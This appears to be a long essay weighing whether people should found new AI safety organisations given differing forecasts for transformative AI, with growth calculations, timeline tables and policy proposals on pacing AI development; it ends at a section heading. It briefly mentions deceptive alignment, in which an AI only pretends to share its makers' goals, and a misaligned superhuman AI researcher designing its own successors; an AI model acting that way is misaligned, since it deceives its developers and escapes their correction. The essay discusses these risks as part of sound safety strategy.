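Hobbhahn also tried to work out how fast the field should grow. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people and the Apollo programme about 400,000. If making AI safe is as hard as either, and 100–500 people were working on it full time in 2023, the field had to grow roughly a thousandfold.

He first used a public forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI was about 2040. A thousandfold increase over about 15 years means growing tenfold every five years, or 58% a year. But he expected transformative AI sooner, and he wanted the first hundredfold increase within three to five years so that people would have time for research that takes a long time to produce results. That requires growing tenfold about every two years, or more than tripling each year. He thought a handful of existing organisations might manage tenfold growth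 in four years, but probably not in two, so he wanted new ones.

The field has grown much more slowly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of technical safety organisations has grown by 24% a year and their staff by 21%, though its count misses many academics.

| Growth rate | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, technical staff | 21% | 12 years | 36 years |
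| Measured, technical organisations | 24% | 11 years | 32 years |
| Hobbhahn's slower case | 58% | 5 years | 15 years |
| Hobbhahn's preferred case | 216% | 2 years | 6 years |

At the measured rates, a field that started growing in 2023 would reach his target between 2055 and 2059. This supports his premise that capacity was growing too slowly, but it also suggests that founding organisations is a weak remedy, because the measured growth already includes the new ones. In the 2025 count, 68 active organisations had about 620 technical staff, an average of nine each. At that size, it would take more than 14,000 organisations to match the Manhattan Project's workforce. Growth on that scale would have to come mostly from very large employers.

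Matching the Manhattan Project's workforce is a doubtful target, because much of that workforce built and ran industrial plants, and nobody has shown that AI safety needs so many people. A comparison with the rest of the AI industry is more useful. A reader of the growth analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was rising by 30–40% a year. If that number grows by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the safety workforce shrinks by about a tenth each year relative to the number of people making AI more capable. This is a reason to want safety to grow faster, even if a few thousand people would be enough.

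Hobbhahn's later writing relies less on headcount. In January 2025 he wrote in *What's the short timeline plan?* that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. A thousandfold increase by the end of 2027 would have required tenfold growth every year. About a year later, in *The case for AGI safety products*, he argued that AI systems would do more of the safety research and that this would take a lot of computing power. He expected that an organisation could spend $10–100 million on computing for such work in 2026 or 2027.

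Investors can often supply that kind of money faster than donors, so Hobbhahn now wants some founders to start companies that sell safety tools, such as software for monitoring AI agents. Apollo became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He would leave theoretical research and most policy work to nonprofits and governments. This case for founding does not depend on finding jobs for thousands of people. If AI agents can do much of the work, a small new group with enough computing power might matter more than its size suggests, though Hobbhahn thought these systems still needed too much human help to scale well.

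### Kidd's case for founders

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, made a related argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). He argued that someone who founds a training programme or research group can recruit and train many others, while a researcher adds one person's work. He too admitted a conflict of interest, and described many of his claims as "hot takes" with less support than he would like.

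Kidd's main evidence is that applications to MATS were growing faster than the field. Mentor applications were rising 50% a year, and fellow applications even faster, while the number of researchers working in the field was rising only 25% a year. After four years at those rates, mentor applications would have grown fivefold and the number of working researchers about two and a half times. Kidd wants the field to grow between 10 and 100 times in eight years, which requires growth of 33–78% a year, but at 25% a year it would grow only sixfold.

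He blames the shortage of founders partly on incentives. Research posts bring more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so a talented person who could either do research or found an organisation usually chooses research. Even admired founders in the field tend to be known for their research. He also thinks that people who enjoy starting companies seldom have the cautious, theoretical habits of mind that lead people to worry about AI. Grantmakers have sometimes discouraged young organisations from growing quickly, which makes founding even less attractive.

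BlueDot Impact's *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* reports that MATS, its best example of what a founder can do, has grown from 15 scholars to 175 fellows and plans to grow another tenfold. But MATS is one of the field's great successes, and an average new programme will grow much less.

Asya Bergal, who funds field-building at Coefficient Giving, gives broader evidence in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (March 2026). She describes a 2023 survey of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked what had most influenced their careers, 60% put a programme or organisation that her team funded among their top four answers. This makes it unlikely that such programmes have no effect. But the survey left out most of the people who went through them and then did something else, so it does not measure how many there were.

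Kidd's growth rates have a similar limitation, since applications can rise faster than the number of capable applicants. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Many of the extra applicants may simply want a well-paid career in machine learning, as one of Kidd's critics suspects.

The main difficulty may also have shifted from finding a job after a training programme to getting into the programme. In 2023 Hobbhahn hoped to see at least half of MATS scholars find jobs immediately after the programme, but he thought the field was nowhere near that. MATS now reports that a large majority of its past fellows went on to work in the field. Not all of them will have found work at once, but the shortage of jobs for people who complete the programme seems much less severe than it was.

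### Whether ideas or mentors are the real shortage

More places would achieve little if the field lacked good research for people to do. Hobbhahn replies that people can learn to lead research, and that he knows several inexperienced people who could direct a group of three to ten. They could spend the first year repeating or extending other people's work while developing their own ideas. Kidd lists lines of research that he thinks could already use more people, including AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He adds that if ideas are scarce, funders should try many at once and expect most to fail.

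These replies show that new groups would have work to do, but not that the work would be worth doing. One of Kidd's readers argued that multiplier effects are easy to overestimate, because newcomers drift from the problems that matter towards easier ones, and thought this had already happened at MATS. Determining whether the newcomers' work is worthwhile would take evidence that AI companies or governments had used it, not just counts of fellows and organisations.

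The objection about mentors is easier to test. Hobbhahn answered in 2023 that every senior researcher was once a junior one, and that many good mentors worked at large companies where they rarely taught anyone. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022, but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Some of the rejected mentors were presumably not good enough, and a new programme would attract fewer mentor applicants than one as prestigious as MATS. Still, MATS has plenty of people willing to teach.

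By 2026 the clearest gaps were in policy research, operations, middle management and recruiting. A reader of Bergal's essay reported that field-builders were redirecting much of their effort towards these roles. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that many projects in the field needed a founder or a couple more excellent hires. These accounts support Kidd's view that founders are scarce, but they weaken Hobbhahn's view that the field has plenty of talent and nowhere to put it. A new organisation needs the managers and operations staff that existing ones are already struggling to find.

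### Founding compared with joining

Anyone able to found an organisation could probably also manage people at an existing one, and one of Hobbhahn's readers guessed that most would do more good as managers. Hobbhahn replied that it depends on how many people they would get to manage, whether their research fits the organisation's plans, and how fast the field has to grow. He expected that a founder could usually build a team faster than a manager could at the pace existing groups were hiring.

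The reader was not convinced. If organisations of all sizes grow by about the same percentage, large ones add more people. A group of 200 that grows by 10% adds 20 people, while a group of ten would have to triple to add as many. Hobbhahn's answer therefore works best for people whose plans existing organisations would not adopt, or who live in a country without one.

Bergal thinks many of the latest hires at places such as METR, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found a field-building organisation or help set its strategy early on, and would have more impact than in their current jobs, though she has no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, did not know how many of them could do this, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Bergal also recommends joining a young organisation as one of its first employees, which avoids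 many of the delays of starting one.

Large AI companies can absorb even more people. One of Kidd's critics argued that anyone who only wants to grow the field should help Anthropic or Google DeepMind hire, although the critic thought the results would often be bad. Kidd replied that a great founder would not expand the field more from inside such a company, but gave little argument for this. Hobbhahn had earlier seen little danger that new organisations would keep good people away from the companies, because the companies have more money, status and computing power and can hire almost anyone they want. By the same reasoning, a new organisation may lose the people it trains to these companies.

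Some safety work should not be left to the AI companies because it depends on independence from them. The companies cannot supply outside scrutiny of themselves, however many safety researchers they employ. Funding can also compromise this independence. According to *We need unhobbled donors* (May 2026), METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation.

On a stricter view, founding is worthwhile only where no existing organisation does the work. A second group in the same area has to build its own management, payroll and reputation before it adds anything, while the first could hire more people. Apollo would have passed this test. Hobbhahn started it after concluding that the greatest danger was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its makers' goals, and that nobody was testing for it.

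But the test would rule out the new groups he recommended in 2023, which were to spend about a year repeating other people's research. A year of practice was a small part of the decade he then expected to have. For a group that starts in December 2026, it could take up all the time before a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives. The strict test makes more sense now that forecasts are shorter. It is still too strict where the existing organisation cannot expand or has lost its independence, because a second group then adds something the first could not provide by hiring.

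### Whether new organisations would speed up AI

An organisation founded to improve AI safety can end up making AI more powerful. Open Philanthropy gave a large early grant to OpenAI, which later became one of the leading developers. Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that an organisation with less than about $50 million could not train models near the frontier anyway. He advised funders to choose leaders with a record of caring about safety, and founders to think about which results to publish.

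The cost of training is now a weaker safeguard, because a small company can sell reinforcement learning environments to AI companies without training a frontier model itself. These environments are practice tasks on which a model improves by trial and error. One of Kidd's critics expects many young founders to end up making them. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that the business had only recently become profitable, and offered to bet that many more would follow within one or two years. Hobbhahn himself has since described the same danger. A company that sells safety tests to AI developers may find that they will pay more for training environments, and its founders can always persuade themselves that the extra money will help safety later.

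Individual careers are more reassuring. About eight MATS alumni work on safety for every one who works on making AI more capable, according to a comment on Bergal's essay. But such counts ignore how much people and organisations differ in their effects. Another reader argued that early field-building also led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if those companies count, it has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for these companies must also credit it with the whole movement that worries about catastrophic risks. She doubts that the world would have used the extra time well without that movement. Whoever is right about the past, she is probably right that one more safety organisation would do much less to speed up AI now that the industry has so much money of its own. The risk of speeding it up is concentrated in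 organisations that sell to AI companies, and is much lower for those that do policy work funded by donations.

### What short timelines do to the argument

Hobbhahn argued that short timelines are a reason to found more organisations, because the same growth has to fit into fewer years. This argument works if transformative AI is a decade away. With one or two years left, even a field that tripled every year would grow only three to nine times, and most of its new members would still be learning the work. An earlier arrival makes extra capacity more urgent, but fewer new organisations can provide it in time.

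Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that large new donors will at first choose among existing organisations, and that money arriving in 2028 may come too late. Someone who founds an organisation now could be ready to use these donations in 2027, instead of losing useful time by waiting for the money before starting.

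Bergal believes that most field-building still makes sense even on very short timelines, except for work with high-school students. She has seen many people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. A reader who expects AI to be better than top human experts in 2028 disagreed, guessing that about half of those who start in AI safety research in the next year will never catch up with AI's research ability. The reader later accepted that this applies much less to policy and communications.

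Bergal's figure of less than a year is also measured from when a person first gets involved, and a new training organisation needs time before that. If someone founds one in January 2027, its first participants start that summer, and they take a year to become useful, they will start contributing in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues think a SAR will probably have arrived by then, whereas on Ord's median of 2038 the participants would still have about ten years.

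## The case for doing only what pays off soon

If a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027, an organisation that matures in 2029 will be too late to influence the decisions its founders cared about. By then, companies will have decided whether to hand their research to AI, how closely people will supervise it and how much computing power to give to safety. Some people in the field conclude that anyone whose work needs more than a year or two to pay off should switch to work that others can use immediately.

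Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, made this case in mid-November 2026. Jurkovic's median for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028, assuming nobody slows development. Jurkovic argued that if the leading company fails to solve alignment while AI is rapidly improving itself, in many cases only a pause or a drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic thinks most people doing nontechnical AI safety work have plans that will not pay off in that time, and should probably change them.

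The argument holds even if transformative AI might not arrive by 2027. Someone able to found an organisation could usually do something useful this month instead, so a slow project has to do more good on average than a quick one, including the cases where it comes too late. If the slow project has a 40% chance of being in time, it must do two and a half times as much good when it succeeds in being in time to match the quick one.

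Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024) goes further. It advises readers that the only tasks that matter are those people must finish before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, because AGI can do the rest. AGI here means AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. The claim assumes that such an AI will act in humanity's interests, which is in doubt. But if it doesn't, most work that takes a long time to pay off would probably be wasted too.

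Jurkovic's dates are early even for this field. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people who worry about AI takeover still think extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. That weakens the case for a 6-to-12-month deadline, but an organisation that needs two years to mature would still have little time left to work.

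### What to do instead of founding

In 2024, Jurkovic advised joining one of the few places that will have influence, such as a leading AI company. Researchers outside the companies were advised to multiply the importance of their topic by the chance that a company will use the results. Jurkovic left the AI safety community off a list of important players, arguing that outsiders without money, reputation or connections would have little say.

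METR's 11-week study of Anthropic led other forecasters to change their dates, which suggests that some outsiders have more influence than that. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. A project inside a host organisation can evidently have influence within three months. But METR already had experienced staff and a reputation, and its access depends on Anthropic's goodwill. A new team could use a host's payroll and legal status much more easily than it could rely on the host's reputation.

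People can also join government. In the autumn of 2026 California's government published a plan that would let the state order a dangerous model shut down, license independent evaluators to examine the large AI companies, and cap the share of computing power that a company gives to AI doing AI research. None of this is law yet. Rob Wiblin expects dozens of state jobs to open as the legislation advances (*California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, December 2026). Someone who takes one of these jobs doesn't have to raise money or find co-founders, though the state's hiring will also take time.

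People can also write plans before anyone asks for them. Jurkovic predicted in 2024 that politicians would want to restrain the AI companies in 2025 or 2026, and that they would adopt poor plans if no good ones were ready. California's plan supports this somewhat, since it approvingly cites the draft safety standards of a group called Guidelight AI Standards. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is much larger. According to *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten, it describes each year until 2040, has more than a dozen supplements on how to carry it out, and depends on the United States and China regulating AI jointly. A government could adopt a safety standard in months, but a treaty with China would probably take far longer.

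For most nontechnical people, Jurkovic now recommends working directly for a slowdown, by persuading AI companies or lobbying California's government. Lobbying in Washington also becomes an option if, within six months, there is an incident roughly ten times as severe as the break-in at Hugging Face. Technical researchers outside the companies could investigate incidents from inside the companies, or measure how much of AI research is automated and where computing power goes. A pause would depend on such measurements.

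### How university groups changed their plans

University AI safety groups are an example of a whole programme redesigned for short timelines. In January 2025, an adviser to these groups collected ideas from organisers at a three-day workshop in Berkeley. The resulting advice was to focus on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a real effect within two to three years, and to replace large events with selective courses and small gatherings. The advice for technically skilled students who could not contribute to safety research within three years was to consider policy, where they would have less to learn first and could practise by answering government requests for comment.

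The adviser told organisers who already did useful research to protect their time for it, because some of the most valuable careers to come out of these groups had been the organisers' own. One reader doubted the preference for graduate students, noting that people with little experience have produced some of the field's best work and that undergraduates may often be the better choice when the deadline is two years away. The adviser found this encouraging, since undergraduates are also easier to recruit.

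The adviser still recommended training successors and writing down how the group works, although this pays off slowly. New students arrive every year, AI might take longer than expected, and reviving a defunct group is much harder than handing over an active one. This has proved sensible. The adviser cited a forecast by Kokotajlo that put a 38% probability on 2025 and 2026, and a group that had planned only for those years would now have no leaders.

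The same reasoning would make the programme more selective today. Two to three years from January 2025 ends in 2027 or early 2028, so a group that kept to that deadline would now look for people who can contribute within about a year. Few first-year students could do that, except perhaps in policy and communications.

### Research that takes years to pay off

Some researchers would postpone any project that consists mostly of engineering, because AI will soon make it much less work. In early 2025, one of them reviewed a year's worth of papers and judged that half were badly timed. For instance, an experiment on attacks against language models had used models that were soon out of date, and could have been done later with less work and more relevant results. The researcher suggested assuming that coding time halves every year, and starting a large project only if there is a clear reason to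 do it now.

Under that rule, a project that takes 12 months today would take three months if it began in two years. The team would save nine months of work but finish 27 months from now instead of 12, which is too late for the handover if a SAR arrives in 2027. The rule is more useful for choosing among projects than for deciding when to finish one. A team could do the thinking now and leave the coding until AI can do it in a few weeks, though it might misjudge when that will be.

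Foundational research raises a different problem, because people might need decades to finish it. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that it can still be worth starting. Human researchers could hand a half-finished theory to AIs, which would develop it into something practical. Without such a start, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about which ideas to pursue. Nesov is thinking of subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason. The argument matters less for methods of monitoring or controlling today's models, which can be used sooner.

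Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, replied that short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. A half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but the hours spent on it could have gone to testing existing models or to policy. If the theory is wrong, passing it on to an AI could also entrench the mistake in the AI's work. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe that their subject still matters. David Manheim, another commenter, sided with Nesov. He argued that superintelligence could be a long way off even if something close to AGI arrives soon, and that aligning the weaker system would not necessarily align the stronger one.

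The tenfold figure is a guess, and Charbel-Raphaël gives no calculation for it. If it is right, it rules out most such work, but a project that was once 20 times as valuable as the alternative would still be twice as valuable.

Since that exchange, AI has become much better at theory. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that staff had been giving models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a new model began to produce groundbreaking results. This strengthens Nesov's case in areas where researchers can state a precise problem and check the answer. But much of agent foundations lacks precise problems, so the most useful thing to hand over to AI may be a well-posed question, which a few people can write in months without founding an institute.

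In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz calls handing alignment to AI close to the worst possible plan, because even a well-meaning system would find the work exceptionally hard and later systems would amplify its mistakes. If he is right, a half-finished theory is unlikely to make the plan work, and theorists need more time to finish the work themselves.

### Making more time

When transformative AI arrives depends partly on people's choices. If companies halved the pace of progress from now on, a milestone 12 months away would take 24 months to reach, and some organisations that would otherwise have been too late would be in time. An organisation that helped cause this slowdown would give all the others more time.

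Lifland and colleagues drew that conclusion from their November forecast. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least a substantially slower pace. They argued that this was urgent because companies are not on track to align a SAR, and a misaligned one would then design its own successors. Their other reason was that China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

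People with more power than forecasters had already asked for ways to slow AI development. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, did not yet call for a slowdown. On September 4, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urging the companies to immediately set up an agreed framework for pacing.

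By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about how to do it. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies base shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On the logarithmic scale that OpenAI uses, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the model that began solving open mathematics problems scored about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, and wants companies to stop at a first limit until they can monitor AI's behaviour better.

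Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, took up the idea on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, without knowing whether its rivals were applying similar standards.

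Hours earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a law. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that it would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement among companies, and its leaders did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

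Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4. His main example, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, is that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model but scores 137 on Anthropic's capability index against 149 for o3. A limit on prediction alone would have stopped the weaker model first. It could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which raises ability without improving text prediction. Kaplan would combine several measures with auditors based inside the companies and a delay before the companies use new models internally.

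Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, so the disagreement over measurement is smaller than it looks. Limits on computing power also miss some progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using that power more efficiently. The harder dispute is over who enforces a limit.

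The delays so far are short. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Amodei's waiting period would add six to nine months if it applied to three successive models. A delay of that length could give enough time to an organisation that would otherwise be slightly late, but not to one that needs several more years.

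### Whether a new organisation could win that time

An organisation founded to slow AI down also has to mature in time, and its deadline is earlier than most because it must succeed before the milestone it wants to delay. Wiblin thinks measures against runaway AI research must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. Some ways of slowing AI are much faster than others.

| Route | When it could take effect | Main obstacle |
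|---|---|---|
| Delay by one company | At once | Rivals may carry on |
| Agreement among companies | As soon as they settle the terms | No agreed measure or means of checking |
| California urgency law | The day the governor signs it | Needs two-thirds of both houses |
| California special session | About three months after the session ends | The governor has to call it |
| Ordinary California law passed in 2027 | January 2028 | Too late for a SAR in 2027 |
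| Federal law | Depends on the bill | A presidential veto |

The federal route looks hardest. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress, so even if all of them agreed, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and discussing the danger is a much smaller step than voting for strict limits. Narrower measures with support in both parties, such as protecting models from theft, have better prospects.

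California's new governor takes office in January. If he called a special session immediately and it ended in March, the law would take effect around the end of June, close to when Wiblin thinks AI might begin to do essentially all of its own development. Anyone who wants to influence the text has only a few months. A new advocacy group would spend much of that time hiring and getting to know legislators. Encode, an advocacy group that helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York, has been operating for about six years, according to 80,000 Hours. It may have had influence well before those laws passed, but there is little reason to expect from its record that a new group could get results in three months. People who want to work on this law would do better to join a group that legislators already know.

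Independent evaluators have a little longer, because they only need to be ready when companies have to submit to inspection, which comes after the legislature votes. Wiblin expects the decisive events within nine months, but he still asks skilled people to "found or join" such organisations because he thinks there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every company in depth. A few experienced people with a host and money already in place might be ready in time, but founders who still have to learn how to evaluate a model probably would not.

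The circularity is therefore less of a problem, because company employees, legislators and established groups can win the first delay and new organisations can use it. But founders who need two years are relying on others to win that delay, or on AI arriving late without one. They should judge how likely either is before they start.

### Plans that work in 2027 and later

*Enough about AI timelines* (April 2025) argues that a campaign for a pause avoids much of this forecasting because its central demand makes sense under many timelines. That is true of the demand, but a particular bill or governor's support may be available only briefly.

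Mowshowitz proposed a more exact test on thezvi in November 2026. A plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. An evaluator that could begin inspections next summer passes, since companies will also need inspecting in 2030. A campaign that spends all its money and goodwill on one bill fails the second part, because it will have nothing left if the bill is defeated and transformative AI takes another five years to arrive.

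A pause campaign can also damage the fallback by drawing safety-minded staff out of AI companies. Scott Alexander worries about activists who urge these people to quit whether or not anyone else stops. If no pause follows, the companies will build the next models with fewer people who care about safety. Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably will not happen, so most of the good outcomes depend on what those people do at the companies. Mowshowitz disagrees in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (thezvi) and thinks public resignations plainly work as a warning. Their dispute matters most to a group that would encourage resignations, since lobbying legislators takes nobody away from the companies.

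The first half of Mowshowitz's test is stricter than his own forecast justifies, because he thinks humanity is unlikely to pass the point of no return in 2027. An organisation that will be ready in January 2028 fails the test, even though by his odds it has a slightly better than even chance of being ready before a SAR.

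## The case for planning across many possible dates

Toby Ord thinks an AI safety organisation is still worth founding if it promises to do enough good. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, he argues that nobody knows when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, and that people should therefore plan for the whole range of credible dates. He calls this having broad timelines, rather than short or long ones.

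### Why the range should be wide

Ord starts from the disagreement among experts, which has persisted through years of new evidence. In January 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Sceptics had moved their predictions much earlier as AI improved, so they were not ignoring the evidence. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to believe that equally well-informed people are almost certainly wrong. Ord points out that in a dispute between equals, the other side sees things more clearly about half the time.

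He adds that many forecasters are very unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for predicting early dates, but the distribution Ord took from him for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) put a 10% chance on the first year and another 10% on dates more than 25 years away. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra all forecast when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach.

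To show what this means for planning, he split Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term.

| Presidential term | Chance that TED-AI arrives in it |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% |
| Any later term | 24% |

The next term is the most likely, but someone who prepared only for it would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong term.

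Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister who hears that experts disagree may choose the most convenient date in the range. Others may wait for the experts to agree, which will probably not happen until events are already under way and only crude responses are left. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he compares the problem to a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan immediately, because there may be no time for anything else. It should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes late.

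### Founding as a slow investment

Ord counts founding an organisation among the earthworks, along with starting a research field, taking a PhD and rising through the ranks of a government. Most of these are worse than quicker options if judged only on the next three years, but their effects can compound. Ord had planned to give away much of his income over his career, then realised he could do far more good by getting others to do the same. He and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

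Ord gives other examples from AI safety. When Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance ten years ago, Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Ord also hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought artificial general intelligence might be too close. There turned out to be enough time, and he often meets people who work on these risks because they read the book.

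These examples show that capable people can wrongly conclude that it is too late. They are weaker evidence about what a typical founder should expect, because Ord chose them after they had succeeded. Also, an organisation founded today would not be seventeen years old until 2043, five years after Ord's own median date for TAI.

### Working out the discount

The discount that Ord applied to writing a book also applies to an organisation that needs five years to mature. If the discount leaves the organisation with 80% of its value, its undiscounted value must be at least 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) that of an alternative that does its good at once. Nikola Jurkovic uses the same arithmetic to reject slow projects, but differs from Ord on the chance of being late and on how much better a slow project can be.

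On the second point, Ord is optimistic. He says a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years to pay off will still be the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. In July he went further and said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He doesn't estimate how often founders have such an advantage. It is probably rare for a founder to have a tenfold advantage if they could instead join a group that already has staff, money and access to AI companies, as many could.

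The chance of founding an organisation too late depends heavily on whose forecast one uses. Suppose a founder starts in December 2026 and the organisation matures two years later, in December 2028. Suppose also that the organisation is worth nothing if the forecast milestone comes first and has its full value otherwise.

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance that the milestone comes first | Value kept |
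|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | TAI | Under 10% | Over 90% |
| Kokotajlo's earlier distribution, as used by Ord | TED-AI | About 28% | About 72% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | At least 35–65% | At most 35–65% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Over 50% | Under 50% |

Ord's figure follows from the 10% chance he gives TAI of arriving within three years, by early 2029. The November figures for TED-AI are limits because they only cover the time to the end of 2027, and some of the remaining probability must fall in 2028. If a third of it does, the organisation keeps 23–43% of its value.

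The gap between the first row and the others is partly due to their different milestones, which could arrive years apart. Ord thinks that even a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre would resemble a brilliant graduate, and might need six months to 20 years of experience to do a senior job well, depending on the job. But an AI might be able to take over the world before it could do every expert's work, in which case TAI would come before TED-AI. The November forecast also leaves out any deliberate slowdown. Ord's dates presumably allow for some delay, since he lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" as a common mistake.

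Even so, the milestones cannot explain the whole gap. The second and third rows both concern TED-AI, yet the organisation's loss rises from 28% in the second to between 35% and 65% or more in the third. A founder who followed Ord's advice and averaged the forecasts, giving equal weight to Ord's forecast and the November one for TED-AI, would keep at most about 65–80%. The organisation would then have to be at least 1.25 to 1.5 times as good as a quick alternative.

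Like the book calculation, these figures ignore how many years of work the organisation gets before the milestone. Ord gives about a 10% chance of TAI by early 2029, 20% by early 2031 and 50% by 2038, and I assume the probability is spread evenly between those dates. If the organisation would do the same amount of good in each of the ten years after December 2028, but stops when TAI arrives, it keeps on average about 70% of its decade of work, instead of over 90%. If it grows as Giving What We Can did, it loses more, because its most productive years come last, when TAI is most likely to have arrived.

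### What changes if AI comes late

If TAI arrives in 2028, Ord expects much of today's world still to be in place, including the same US president, leading companies and main technologies. By 2035, little of that is safe to assume. A burst bubble could have ruined today's leading AI companies. American limits on chip sales might have pushed China to build a stronger chip industry. China might also have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its largest chip supplier. Unemployment from AI could have reached double digits and made voters far more willing to regulate it. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote.

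If transformative AI comes late, people who warn about it might also have lost much of their influence, after many years without the transformation they predicted. The Forethought essay therefore advises them to avoid statements that would discredit them in that case. It also advises them to be less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world, to spend less time on daily news about who is ahead, and not to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the leading companies and governments.

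This affects a founder's choice of mission and allies. A group set up to persuade one administration may have nobody to talk to after the next election. An evaluator that relies on one company's goodwill could lose its access if the company changed its mind, and could lose much of its purpose if the company fell behind. It would be safer to define the mission by a lasting need, such as independent testing of the most capable systems, and to build relationships with several companies and both political parties. That takes time, however, and a group that has to influence decisions in 2027 can work only with the people who will make them.

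Some projects make sense only if there is enough time before TAI. Ord gives the example of a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if TAI were two years away but could be the most important project if it were ten. He also suggests work on international treaties, alternatives to today's alignment methods, and institutions for a world with little work left for humans. Some of these look hopeless now but may not later. Mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters, and the longer TAI takes, the more likely national or international projects are to replace companies at the frontier.

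### Sharing out the dates

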